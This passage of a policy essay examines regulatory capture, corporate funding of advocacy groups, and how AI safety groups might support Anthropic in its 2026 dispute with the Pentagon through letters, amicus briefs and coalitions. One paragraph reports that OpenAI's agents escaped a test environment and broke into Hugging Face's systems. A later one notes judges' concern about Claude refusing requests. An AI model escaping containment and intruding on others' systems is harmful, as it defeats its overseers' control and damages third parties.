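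Selznick distinguished giving people real influence from giving them only the appearance of it. An AI company gives only the appearance when it puts a critic on an advisory board that decides nothing, and it gains respectability while giving up little. The Tennessee Valley Authority's experience is the more serious warning for an alliance. A small advocacy group that plans a campaign with a company will have fewer lawyers, less information and less to lose, and it may soon be working mainly on the company's priorities.

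### The regulator, the firm and a third player

Ian Ayres, a legal scholar, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, treated advocacy groups as a remedy for capture. They set out the idea in *Tripartism* (1991) and included it in their book the following year. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, start from a game that the political scientist John Scholz had devised. A factory emits sulphur. The factory can comply in good faith or evade the rules, and its regulator can be flexible about technicalities or insist on every rule. The game gives these illustrative results for a year:

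| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator insists on every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Factory complies in good faith | 100 tons removed; factory pays $2 million | 125 tons removed; factory pays $4 million |
| Factory evades | 50 tons removed; factory pays $1 million | 75 tons removed; factory pays $3 million |

The regulator gets 25 more tons removed by being strict, whatever the factory does, and the factory saves $1 million by evading, whatever the regulator does. If they deal with each other only once, the regulator will be strict and the factory will evade. The factory will then remove 75 tons at a cost of $3 million, when cooperation would have removed 100 tons for $2 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

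Repeated dealings can solve this problem. If the regulator starts out flexible but turns strict after each evasion until the factory complies again, the factory no longer gains by evading. This strategy, called tit for tat, only works if both sides expect to meet often enough for later losses to outweigh an immediate gain.

But officials who meet the same managers every month can become their friends or take their bribes. In a 1986 study of 96 Australian regulators, Peter Grabosky and Braithwaite found that agencies prosecuted less when they dealt with few companies, covered a single industry, sent the same inspectors back and hired from the industry. Either trust or capture could explain that. Agencies traditionally guard against corruption by rotating inspectors and limiting their discretion, but both also destroy the trust that makes cooperation possible.

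Ayres and Braithwaite would keep the long relationships and add a public-interest group as a third player, an arrangement they call tripartism. The group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with the firm, and have the same right to take the firm to court. In a factory with a union, for example, an elected safety representative could accompany the government inspector, attend the closing meeting and receive the report. If the inspector let a dangerous machine keep running, the representative could take the firm to court.

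### How much sympathy is too much

Ayres and Braithwaite also show that some sympathy for the firm is useful. They describe capture as the weight that a regulator gives to the firm's interests. If that weight is *a*, a number from 0 to 1, then:

regulator's captured payoff = (1 − *a*) × its original payoff + *a* × the firm's payoff

At 0 the regulator ignores the firm's interests, and at 1 it cares about nothing else. Capture can then take three forms:

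- Inefficient capture: the two sides were cooperating, but the firm starts to cheat and the regulator lets it.
- Zero-sum capture: the two sides were fighting, and the regulator gives up while the firm goes on cheating.
- Efficient capture: the two sides were fighting, but the regulator stops punishing good behaviour, so the firm can afford to behave well.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that cooperation is worth 8 to each side and a fight is worth 4. If only one side cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 10. A regulator with no sympathy for the firm (*a* = 0) would turn on a cooperative one, because 10 is more than 8. If *a* is 0.3, turning on a cooperative firm is worth only 7, so the regulator leaves it alone. Tolerating a cheat is worth 3, less than the 4 from fighting, so the regulator still punishes cheats. At 0.5, tolerating a cheat is worth 5, and the regulator stops punishing.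 In this example, the regulator both leaves cooperative firms alone and punishes cheats only when *a* is between 0.2 and 0.4.

An advocate needs the same balance. A group with no sympathy for Anthropic would have kept quiet, or even applauded, when the government punished it for refusing a contract term, while a group with too much would also excuse Anthropic when it broke a promise. A group can back the company in a dispute with the state and still be a good watchdog, as long as it remains able to oppose the company later. But nobody can measure their own *a*, and the influences Kwak described raise it gradually.

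### Why a watchdog needs rivals

A company that can capture a regulator can try to capture the watchdog too, and a second watchdog added to check the first could be captured in the same way. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore want what they call contestable guardianship, in which other groups, or other members of the same group, can replace a watchdog that has become too lenient. This requires that everyone can see the deals the watchdog makes. Most members will never read the minutes, but a few will, and the risk that they will object keeps the leaders honest. Braithwaite had headed Australia's federation of consumer groups, where members sometimes ousted a representative after reading the reports from official committees.

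Having more groups also helps. If several groups can take a firm to court as well as the regulator, the firm has to win over every one of them to avoid a lawsuit. With ten groups, that costs about eleven times as much as winning over the regulator alone. Some people can't be bought at all, and Ayres and Braithwaite ask what company would be foolish enough to try to bribe the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader.

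The calculation assumes the groups are independent of one another. Twenty AI safety groups that depend on the same grantmaker, hire from the same movement and read the same forums may be almost as easy to capture as two or three. A field like that needs some groups that are harsher on the companies, and some with quite different politics, even if the moderate groups find them embarrassing.

Harsh critics can do damage as well. Ayres and Braithwaite worried about zealous groups that attack cooperative firms because conflict brings in members and donations. They thought this happens mostly when officials exclude groups from real decisions, leaving them only symbolic victories to offer supporters. The evidence on this was mixed. Scholz found that American states where workers filed more safety complaints enforced the law less effectively, though poor enforcement may have caused the complaints.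 The 1991 abstract described the whole proposal as "purely theoretical". Braithwaite (2005) later argued for arranging guardians in a circle rather than a hierarchy with the state at the top. Under that arrangement, advocates in the Anthropic dispute would watch both the department and the company, which would also watch each other.

### What company money does to advocacy groups

Economists and medical researchers have better evidence on what happens when firms fund the groups that speak for the public. American federal agencies must invite public comments on most new rules. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand et al., 2021) matches more than a decade of these comments, beginning in 2003, with the grants that large companies' charitable foundations reported to the tax authorities.

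Shortly after a company's foundation gave money to a non-profit, the non-profit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company. Its comments also resembled the company's more closely than other non-profits' comments on the same rule did. When a company's recent grantees had commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule more closely resembled the company's own comments. Because the grants are legal and hard to trace, an official reading the comments would usually think that two independent groups agreed.

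*Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), an earlier paper by several of the same economists, estimated that only about 6 per cent of large companies' charitable giving was politically motivated, but that this was still more than twice what their political action committees gave to candidates.

In late 2015 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a draft guideline urging doctors to prescribe fewer opioid painkillers for chronic pain. *Financial Conflicts of Interest and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's 2016 Guideline* (Lin et al., 2017) examined the 158 organisations that commented on the draft. Groups with money from opioid manufacturers opposed it significantly more often than groups with no money from drug or device companies. But some of the opposition was reasonable. The CDC replaced the guideline in 2022, partly because doctors and insurers had applied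 it so rigidly that some patients suffered.

Many patient groups take company money. Susannah Rose and colleagues (2017) surveyed a random sample of American groups, and 289 replied. About two thirds of these had taken money from industry, and about 12 per cent received more than half of their income from it. Only about 8 per cent said they had felt pressure to adapt their positions to a corporate donor's interests. Matthew McCoy and colleagues (2017) examined the 104 largest groups and found that at least 83 per cent took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies, and at least 39 per cent had a current or former industry executive on the board.

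Alice Fabbri and colleagues (2020) combined 26 studies of patient and consumer groups in *Industry funding of patient and health consumer organisations*. Only 27 per cent of the groups that took industry money disclosed it on their websites. In the four studies that compared funding with positions on controversial questions, the funded groups generally supported their sponsors' interests.

### Choosing friends or changing minds

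These results may arise because companies choose groups that already agree with them, or because the money changes what groups say. The opioid study can't distinguish the two explanations because it looked at each group only once. A charity for people in severe pain might oppose limits on painkillers with or without a manufacturer's money, and a manufacturer would naturally fund it.

Bertrand and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of a grant by comparing what the same non-profits did before and after receiving one. The change after a grant is hard to explain if companies merely fund groups that already supported them. Still, a company might learn that a rule is coming and give money to a group it expects to comment in its favor.

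The patient groups' answers about pressure don't settle the matter either. Only 8 per cent reported feeling pressure, which may mean that most groups sincerely agree with their donors, but people influenced in the way Kwak described would also say they felt no pressure.

Selective funding does harm even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose ten AI safety groups disagree about whether Anthropic should exist, and Anthropic's employees fund the five that think it should. None of the ten changes its position, but after a few years the five funded groups have large staffs and press offices, some of the others have closed, and officials hear a consensus that the donors created.

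Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI. She accused the field's largest funder of refusing her organisation money "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The accusation is unproven, and a funder could refuse the group simply because it doubts that protests work, but outsiders would see the same refusal in either case.

Influence is more dangerous to an individual group, and it mostly appears as silence. Researchers can count the comments a group submits but not the ones it decides not to write. An advocate can at least compare what the group said before and after it received the money, on a question where the funder's interest conflicts with the group's mission. Anthropic provided a good test in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause if its safety work fell behind. A group that had praised the promise should have commented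 on its removal. The comment didn't have to be hostile, since two informed critics came to prefer the new policy. But if the group said nothing and could not explain why, its supporters should worry.

### Where the money for AI safety comes from

The largest established funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its money comes overwhelmingly from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Coefficient Giving has directed about $7 billion since 2014 and expects to give $2 billion in 2026, half of it to global health charities. The funder has acknowledged holding "a concentrated share" of the philanthropic funding for AI safety and asked other donors to correct its blind spots.

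Donations from a Facebook fortune can still leave the field with ties to a particular AI company. Anthropic listed Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder, among the investors when it announced its first large funding round in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led that round, is also an important donor to AI safety.

Much more money may come from Anthropic's founders and employees. The seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Transformer calculated that, at the company's February valuation of $380 billion, these pledges would be worth about $37.8 billion, more than five times what Coefficient has directed in its history. Other employees have made pledges too. Nothing forces the founders to follow through, and much of the money may go to malaria nets or political candidates.

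| Source | Amount | Connection to an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $2 billion in 2026, for all causes | Main donor invested early in Anthropic |
| Anthropic's co-founders | About $37.8 billion pledged, at the February valuation | Their wealth is mostly Anthropic shares |
| Anthropic, to Public First Action | $20 million | Direct gift from the company |
| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion planned for 2026, for all causes | Its wealth depends on OpenAI's value |

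Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. He relies on a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff together had about $370 billion to give and assumed they would spend a tenth of it each year. Only part of this would go to AI safety, and share prices could fall. TNW points out that a crash would cut funding for scrutiny of AI companies, perhaps when it was most needed. Foundations could reduce that risk by selling their AI shares soon and diversifying.

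Some of the money already pays for scrutiny. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in outside investigators from two non-profits, and one of them, Redwood Research, had received a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient the previous November. This raises little concern about independence, since OpenAI's own shares did not pay for the grant. There would be more concern if Anthropic shares paid for an investigation of Anthropic. Anthropic's new safety policy asks for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company, but Karnofsky acknowledged that its employees could become major donors to the organisations best placed to do the reviewing.

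Public First Action, an advocacy group that supports AI safety legislation and is linked to three political action committees, has the most direct connection. Anthropic gave it $20 million early in 2026. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* reports that the group had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, including $20 million in the previous ten days. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing more, so the company supplied at most a quarter of the total. The public cannot tell who supplied most of the rest.

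Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that the group had passed at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors to committees that campaign in elections. None of that money came from Anthropic's $20 million, which the company had barred from use in federal elections. The secrecy is legal but awkward for a group whose leading demand is transparency from AI companies. Transformer has its own ties here, since Coefficient is its main funder.

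### The case for taking the money

Defenders of these arrangements first point out that donors differ. Anthropic's engineers have their own opinions, and some may well fund criticism of their employer. Coefficient's money comes mainly from Facebook, and Berger says "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". The largest individual donor disclosed by the committees linked to Public First Action is Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave $500,000.

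This is a good reply to the claim that Dario Amodei directs the whole field. It is a weaker reply to concerns about selection, because donors with similar jobs, friends and shares can prefer similar groups without being told to. Their disagreements help only if some of the money goes to groups that want to constrain Anthropic.

Without the money, many of these groups could not exist. The public won't pay for its own watchdog, for the reason Stigler gave, and Berger says that governments move too slowly to build safeguards in time. An imperfect investigator is better than none, and OpenAI might never have let a government agency in as quickly. But these points are a better defense of the field as a whole than of each grant. METR, the other non-profit that investigated OpenAI's agents, refuses money from AI companies and their executives and still does influential work. A group that says it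 had no alternative should be able to name the other donors it asked.

The political argument for the money is that the other side has more. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reports that Leading the Future, a political action committee that favours rapid development and light regulation, had raised more than $140 million with its affiliates by April 2026. The committee itself raised $25 million in the first quarter, all from Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their venture capital firm. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another major donor. Public First Action had about $50 million in cash at the time. Cohen said he gave to counteract the industry's spending.

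Candidates who support AI regulation need help against spending on that scale. The comparison justifies Public First Action's size, but it doesn't make the group a credible judge of its founding donor. A voter who sees the advertisements could reasonably conclude that two groups of AI companies are fighting over who will write the rules. Safety campaigners can accept that impression in an election and still keep the organisations that evaluate models, testify to Congress or advise courts independent of that money.

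### What one more alliance costs

The cost of backing a company depends on how close the advocate already is to it. An advocate can estimate this by asking what would happen if it published a damaging and well-founded report about the company next month:

1. How much of next year's budget might disappear, counting gifts from the company's employees and investors as well as the company itself?
2. What access would it lose, such as early use of models, data or private briefings?
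3. Which of its staff used to work for the company, hope to work there or are married to someone who does?
4. Would officials who dislike the company believe the report, and would they believe its next defence of the company?

Two hypothetical groups are considering filing a brief in support of Anthropic. The first has thousands of small donors, has criticised Anthropic before and gets no money from its staff. Filing would do little to compromise its independence, and judges would have no obvious reason to discount its arguments. The second expects Anthropic's employees to provide 60 per cent of next year's budget. The shares behind those grants may rise if the company wins, so the group has a financial interest in the case. Its brief might be just as well argued, but the government's lawyers could damage it in one sentence by pointing out the funding. Filing would also make the group's later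 criticism of Anthropic look like a dispute between allies, or its silence look bought.

The groups that lose the least independence by supporting a company are therefore usually the ones whose support is most valuable. A group with close ties should be slower to take the company's side, even when the company is right, and should first ask whether a more distant group could make the same argument. If none will, it may decide that defending the principle justifies the damage to its independence, especially when the government's act threatens every critic of the state, not just one company.

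A group that stays silent to look independent may still be letting its relationship with Anthropic decide what it says. This is the case if it would have defended a company it had no ties to against the same treatment, but abandons Anthropic out of embarrassment. Dependence on the state can also influence what advocates say. A group that relies on government grants, or on invitations from a defence ministry, should ask what it would lose by criticising the Pentagon before it calls its neutrality principled.

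## Choose the form of support

An advocate who decides to help a company can still choose how closely to work with it. In the Anthropic dispute some groups published their own opinions, some signed letters, and dozens filed briefs. The main forms of support, from loosest to closest, are:

| Form | What it can add | What the advocate commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Public criticism of both sides | A view neither party holds | Its own words |
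| Letter to Congress | Pressure on people who can change the law | A text shared with the other signatories |
| Brief for neither party | Law or facts the judge might miss | An argument, but no preferred winner |
| Separate brief for the company | A reason to rule for the company, in the advocate's words | The result the company wants |
| Shared brief | Proof that groups with different politics agree | Every sentence in a joint text |
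| Legal representation of staff | Knowledge from inside the companies | Loyalty and confidentiality towards the clients |
| Standing coalition | Permanent staff and repeated lobbying | Joint positions on questions that have not come up yet |
| Money | The means to do any of the above on a larger scale | Continuing dependence, if the company is the donor |

The order is approximate because wording matters too. A group that warmly praises a company in its own brief may end up closer to that company than a group that signs a dry joint letter.

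### Criticising both sides

PauseAI, an international group separate from Holly Elmore's PauseAI US, campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development. Its article *The Anthropic saga exposes AI's regulatory black hole*, published soon after the ultimatum expired, said that Anthropic "deserves credit for holding its two red lines", but that avoiding such harms was the least anyone should expect of an AI company. PauseAI cared more about Anthropic's promise to pause, which the company had dropped in the same week and which PauseAI thought might have slowed the race. It noted that Anthropic had raised $30 billion in February and suggested that pleasing investors was taking priority over safety. PauseAI trusted neither companies nor governments as sole stewards of AI, so it asked for binding national regulation and a global treaty.

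The post didn't compromise PauseAI's independence, and it probably helped Anthropic slightly, because a group that thinks the company should not be building its products had agreed with it about something. But PauseAI made mistakes that a critic of both sides needs to avoid. It said that American law already restricts mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, then quoted Amodei explaining that the government may legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements without a warrant. It also claimed that Amodei had called his own technology "incompatible with democratic values", when he was objecting to particular uses of it. Readers who notice these mistakes will trust the group's next criticism of Anthropic less.

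This form is also limited because nobody has to respond to it. Officials can ignore a blog post, but a judge must rule on a motion, and a committee chair may at least have to explain why there was no hearing.

### Writing to Congress

In early March more than 30 former defence officials and technology policy leaders asked Congress to investigate the Pentagon's threat to use § 3252 against Anthropic. The signatories included Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, two former navy secretaries, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, and Alexandra Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT). They called designating an American company under a law that Congress had aimed at foreign adversaries a "dangerous precedent". Protect Democracy, a non-profit opposed to abuses of executive power, also signed the letter, and its *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government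 overreach* (2026) describes it.

The signatories of a letter like this ask a public body to do its job, which commits them to less than asking a court to rule for Anthropic would. Someone who thinks the Pentagon should be free to use AI as it likes could have signed a letter about the misuse of § 3252, as long as it did not also endorse the red lines. A letter also reaches the people who could write a surveillance law or tighten the definition of a supply-chain risk. But members of Congress know that signing demands little, which weakens the letter.

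### A brief for neither party

Access Now, the Center for Constitutional Rights, the Abolitionist Law Center and Tech Justice Law filed a brief in California on 13 March that supported neither side. They thought Anthropic's red lines were too weak. Anthropic ruled out fully autonomous weapons, but the military was already using Claude in Iran, where AI could recommend a target within seconds. The groups argued that a human approving strikes at that speed is a rubber stamp. They put civilian deaths in Iran by then at more than 1,200, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court* (2026). They told the court that military officials and Anthropic's officers risked prosecution for war crimes. Maddy Batt of Tech Justice Law added that Anthropic's limits would still permit mass surveillance of non-citizens in the United States.

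On 24 June the same four filed again, joined by SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinational companies. Tech Justice Law's *Tech and Human Rights Groups File Amicus Brief* (2026) describes their request that the court explicitly remind both parties of their duties under the laws of war.

These groups were clearly not Anthropic's supporters, and they put a serious objection on the record. But Judge Lin had to decide whether the government could punish Anthropic, and she could do that without discussing targeting in Iran. A brief for neither party is more likely to influence a ruling if it addresses something the judge must decide. For example, a safety group could have told the D.C. Circuit how a broad reading of "manipulate" would affect every supplier that builds safeguards into its models, without taking a position on whether Anthropic should win.

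This form of support suits advocates who think both parties are wrong. It is less suitable for those who agree with the company on the legal question but are embarrassed to say so, because they would be withholding help on the one point the court can settle.

### A separate brief for the company

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and CDT filed a joint brief in the D.C. Circuit on 16 March, asking the judges to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case continued. Their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) states that Anthropic consented to the brief and that the government took no position. The brief addressed only surveillance, and a footnote explained that autonomous weapons, though important, were beyond its scope. The two organisations therefore never had to defend Anthropic's views on a subject outside their expertise.

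The ACLU and CDT gave the judges facts about surveillance that helped explain why Anthropic's warnings mattered. The Defense Intelligence Agency had admitted buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years, and its analysts needed only internal approval to search it. A firm had also sold the military location data from ordinary apps, including a popular Muslim prayer app. The D.C. Circuit requires anyone filing separately to certify that a separate brief is necessary, and the two groups said that no party or other known amicus was addressing these issues. Advocates could usefully apply the same test even where no court requires it.

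ACLU and CDT also stated that neither party had written the brief or contributed money intended to pay for it. This kind of statement offers limited reassurance because the only funding it covers is for the brief itself. A group that received half its income from Anthropic's employees could truthfully make the same statement.

Advocates can ask for the same ruling with more or less praise for the company. ACLU and CDT called Anthropic's commitment to guardrails "laudable" and said it was right to insist on them. They wanted the judges to see the value of the speech the government had punished. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre technology think tank, also wanted the designation suspended, but its *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) started by saying that the department's power over supply chains "deserves serious respect", and argued that Congress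 had attached conditions to that power. A group worried about its independence would do better to follow the foundation and support the ruling without complimenting the company.

### A shared brief

On 17 June, five organisations filed a joint brief asking Lin to rule for Anthropic without a trial and to hold the § 3252 designation unlawful (FIRE, 2026). They were the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), which defends free speech whatever the speaker's politics; the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF); the Cato Institute, which promotes free markets and limited government; the First Amendment Lawyers Association; and Chamber of Progress, a coalition of technology companies. The same groups had appeared earlier in the D.C. Circuit.

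A judge might discount a complaint about the Trump administration from a group that always opposes it, but would find it harder to dismiss one that both Cato and EFF sign. Sharing the work also saves money. However, each group puts its name to everything in the text. This brief called the Pentagon's conduct a "temper tantrum" and treated Claude's output as expression that the Constitution protects. An AI safety group that hopes to regulate what models produce should think hard before endorsing the second claim.

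Co-signers also have their own ties to companies. Chamber of Progress says its corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions, according to National Law Review's *Chamber of Progress*. That rules out formal control but not the informal influence that Kwak and the grant studies describe. Amazon and Google have both been partners, and Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that Google and Amazon's cloud subsidiary each owned at least a tenth of Anthropic's shares. These ties don't compromise EFF, which has tens of thousands of paying members. But a smaller group should find out who funds its co-signers, because the government's lawyers are likely to look into it.

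EFF showed how to sign a joint text without adopting its limits. In March it argued under its own name that limits should be set by law, not by chief executives. When Lin ruled in August, EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) praised the judge for rejecting the Pentagon's retribution, not the company for winning.

### Representing people who work for AI companies

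Protect Democracy also acted as counsel, filing a brief through its AI for Democracy Action Lab for OpenAI and Google employees who signed in a personal capacity. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the more than 30 signatories included Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. The signatories argued that the Pentagon could have cancelled the contract and hired another company, and that today's best AI systems cannot safely handle fully autonomous killing. Nearly 900 employees of the two firms had separately urged their own managers to refuse such work. Relations between the AI companies' chief executives were less friendly at the time, with Amodei calling OpenAI's Pentagon deal "safety theater".

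Representing insiders gets information to a court from people who build the technology and might not speak without a lawyer. It also restricts the advocate more than filing a brief does. Lawyers can't act against their clients in the same matter and must keep what clients tell them secret, so the organisation may learn something alarming that it cannot publish.

Protect Democracy's clients were individuals who worked for Anthropic's competitors, so it took on no duty to Anthropic. Representing Anthropic's own staff in support of the company would create a closer tie. But the same skills would be most useful to the public if an employee wanted to report that Anthropic was breaking its promises. An organisation that represents employees who support the company should also offer to represent those who want to report it, and say so before anyone needs the help.

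### Standing coalitions and money

TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Software & Information Industry Association filed together in the D.C. Circuit. These trade associations represent hundreds of technology companies, many of which sell to the government. According to TechNet's summary, they objected that the department had turned a dispute over commercial terms into a supply-chain risk that affects the whole industry. Their members wanted predictable procurement. The summary did not cover whether the government should surveil Americans or use weapons that select human targets on their own.

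These associations are standing coalitions, with permanent offices funded by their members. Safety groups and insurers built one for road safety in 1989, and AI safety groups could in theory do the same with AI companies. The difficulty is such partners' other policy goals. TechNet, the Information Technology Industry Council, the Software & Information Industry Association and Microsoft, all of which backed Anthropic in court, also appear in the Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework*. So does Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz. The list also covers Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, a bill to let AI developers apply for waivers from federal rules.

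A safety group that opposes the bill can still file on the same side as TechNet in one case. In a permanent coalition, it would have to keep arguing about the bill or agree to stay quiet about it. For most safety groups, the bill matters more than Anthropic's contract. Until AI companies have an interest in safety as steady as the insurers' was, a coalition for one bill is safer than one for AI policy in general.

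Money is the closest form of support because its influence continues after the dispute ends. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars does not need an advocate's donations, so the money usually goes from the company to the advocate instead, as when Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action.

### Do mixed coalitions win?

By 22 April, Anthropic's lawyers could list 44 supporters of its motion asking the D.C. Circuit to suspend the designation, counting a group of 149 former judges as one. Besides the organisations already described, they included retired military officers, former national security officials, Catholic theologians, and investors who focus on social justice. Nobody had filed in support of the government. The court still refused the suspension, and in September it ruled for the government.

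*Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) found that the briefs in the California case also overwhelmingly supported Anthropic. Anthropic won that case. A wide range of amici supported it in both cases, but the results differed, so the two cases are weak evidence of whether the briefs mattered.

Larger studies suggest that the first few supporting briefs matter more than later ones. *The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on the Supreme Court* (2000), by Joseph Kearney and Thomas Merrill, examined more than 6,000 cases decided between 1946 and 1995. One or two briefs for a party whose opponent had none may have improved its chances of winning, but a larger advantage in numbers added little. The briefs may not have caused this pattern, since interest groups choose which cases to enter, and the Court has changed since 1995. Still, an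 advocate who plans to file the forty-fifth brief for the same side should have something new to say.

Coalitions may matter more in politics than in court, because legislators are supposed to care how many kinds of people want something. The political scientist Wiebke Marie Junk tested this in *When Diversity Works* (2019), using data on lobbying coalitions across 50 policy issues in five European countries. She reasoned that a coalition of different interests, such as businesses and campaign groups, signals broad support to policymakers. But its members find it harder to cooperate, and each has an incentive to leave the work to the others. She expected public attention to determine which effect was stronger.

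She did find that coalitions of similar groups were more likely to succeed on issues that attracted little attention, while diverse coalitions did better on prominent issues. In a related study, *Prioritized Interests* (2020), Geoffrey Lorenz found that US congressional committees were more likely to take up bills whose supporters represented a wide range of interests.

Neither study proves that diversity caused the success, because groups may find it easier to recruit unusual partners for a cause that is already winning. Junk's study also covered European policy disputes rather than an American lawsuit about one firm. But her result gives advocates a sensible rule of thumb. The Anthropic dispute was front-page news in March 2026, when an odd mixture of signatories could impress members of Congress. The details of a surveillance bill or a procurement regulation will get far less attention,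 and like-minded groups will probably do better working on them without the companies. This approach would also keep advocates from appearing beside Anthropic too often.

### The value of an unlikely ally

The theory behind mixed coalitions is partly about information. Political scientist Randall Calvert's *The Value of Biased Information* (1985) showed that a decision-maker can rationally learn a lot from an adviser with a known bias. The decision-maker learns little from advice that fits the bias, since the adviser would have given it anyway, but advice that goes against the bias was probably based on strong evidence.

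Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the government abused its power over a company. She hears from a group that usually likes the company and a group that usually criticises it:

| | Chance it backs the company if there was an abuse | Chance it backs the company if there was none | Senator's belief in an abuse if it backs the company | Senator's belief if it does not |
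|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly group | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Critical group | 50% | 5% | 91% | 34% |

Because she started at 50 per cent, her new belief after hearing support is the first column divided by the sum of the first two. For the critical group, that is 50 ÷ 55, or 91 per cent. The friendly group's support barely raises her belief, but its refusal to help lowers it a great deal, since even the company's friends apparently saw nothing to defend.

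By this standard, Microsoft's support gave the judges little evidence about right and wrong. Microsoft is a large defence contractor and a strategic partner of Anthropic. Its goal also differed from that of many of Anthropic's other supporters. Lima-Strong and Hendrix report that it asked for a pause and hoped for a negotiated settlement that would set no broad legal precedent. A civil liberties group that joined the case to win a ruling against retaliation would not have got that ruling if the case had settled as Microsoft hoped.

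The support from OpenAI's employees was surprising, because Anthropic's defeat might have brought their employer more government work. Support from Google's employees was less surprising, even though they signed as individuals, because Google owns a large stake in Anthropic. Dean Ball was a stronger unlikely ally, since he worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025 and appears on Anthropic's list as a critic of that administration. Leon Panetta, who once ran both the CIA and the Pentagon, joined Anthropic's supporters in October, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. His experience gives his objection weight, though less against Trump because he served under a Democrat.

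### What a safety group would add

By the end of March, Microsoft and the trade associations had told the courts about the harm to business, and free speech groups had raised the First Amendment. Yet hardly any organisation on the D.C. Circuit list was founded to reduce the dangers of AI. Safety groups may have had good reasons to stay out, including their ties to Anthropic. But these groups want AI companies to face more regulation, so if one had objected to the designation, officials would have found it hard to describe the opposition as an industry protecting its sales.

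Some safety groups also test models. Claude's refusals and the opacity of the technology worried Judges Katsas and Rao. An independent tester could have reported how often Claude and its competitors refuse legitimate requests, and explained how a customer can check a new version before installing it. Courts reviewing an agency's decision mostly consider only the evidence the agency had, so the D.C. Circuit might have given such testing little weight. A congressional committee would not be restricted in this way and might be the better audience.

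The group would first have to be credible as a critic. If it has defended Anthropic in every previous dispute, the senator will move it from the bottom row of the table to the top, and its support will raise her belief to 54 per cent instead of 91. Even if she doesn't suspect a bribe, she will discount its support once she notices that it always reaches the same conclusion. If she can't tell the group apart from others that share its funders, she will discount their support too.

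Mild, occasional criticism won't prevent this, because a friend of the company would offer it too. The group has to oppose Anthropic on something the company strongly wants to avoid, such as a binding limit on training, and do so when the facts call for it, not to meet a quota. A group that attacks every AI company regardless of the facts has the opposite problem. PauseAI's criticism of Anthropic surprised nobody, but its one sentence crediting the company was worth more, and would have been worth still more in a court filing.

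Defending other targets of government punishment also helps an organisation show that it isn't favouring an AI company. In November 2026 the ACLU represented the Council on American-Islamic Relations in court in Florida. State officials had labelled the Muslim civil rights organisation a terrorist group without charging it with a crime. As in the Anthropic case, the ACLU objected to officials punishing an organisation with a label.

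A safety group without that record can supply some of the same evidence in its brief. American amicus briefs normally open with a statement of who the filers are and why they care about the case. The group could use that statement to list the money it receives from Anthropic's staff and investors, the Anthropic policies it has opposed and the laws it wants to impose on the company. It could then ask the judges to rule in the company's favour on the designation alone.

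## Choose the argument and foresee its later use

A court that rules for Anthropic has to give a reason, and other companies can use that reason after the dispute is over. When an appeals court adopts an argument, the lower courts in its region have to follow it. A trial judge's ruling binds no other judge, but lawyers can still cite it. Even a losing argument stays on the public record, and a company can quote it against the advocate who made it. An advocate who wants rules requiring AI companies to test their models, publish the results or limit what chatbots say should check whether its argument for Anthropic would help a company resist those rules.

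Anthropic's supporters mainly used four arguments against the designations. From narrowest to broadest, they were:

| Argument | What a win establishes | How a company could use it against a safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| The statute does not cover the case | One law gives officials less power than they claimed | To resist a regulator that applies an old law to AI |
| The government skipped required steps | Officials must give notice and reasons before they act | To delay an urgent order against a dangerous model |
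| The government punished criticism | Officials may not penalise a firm for its public statements | To call an investigation revenge for lobbying |
| A model's design and outputs are speech | Rules about a model's behaviour need a strong justification | To attack required safeguards, published reports and limits on outputs |

### The statute does not cover the case

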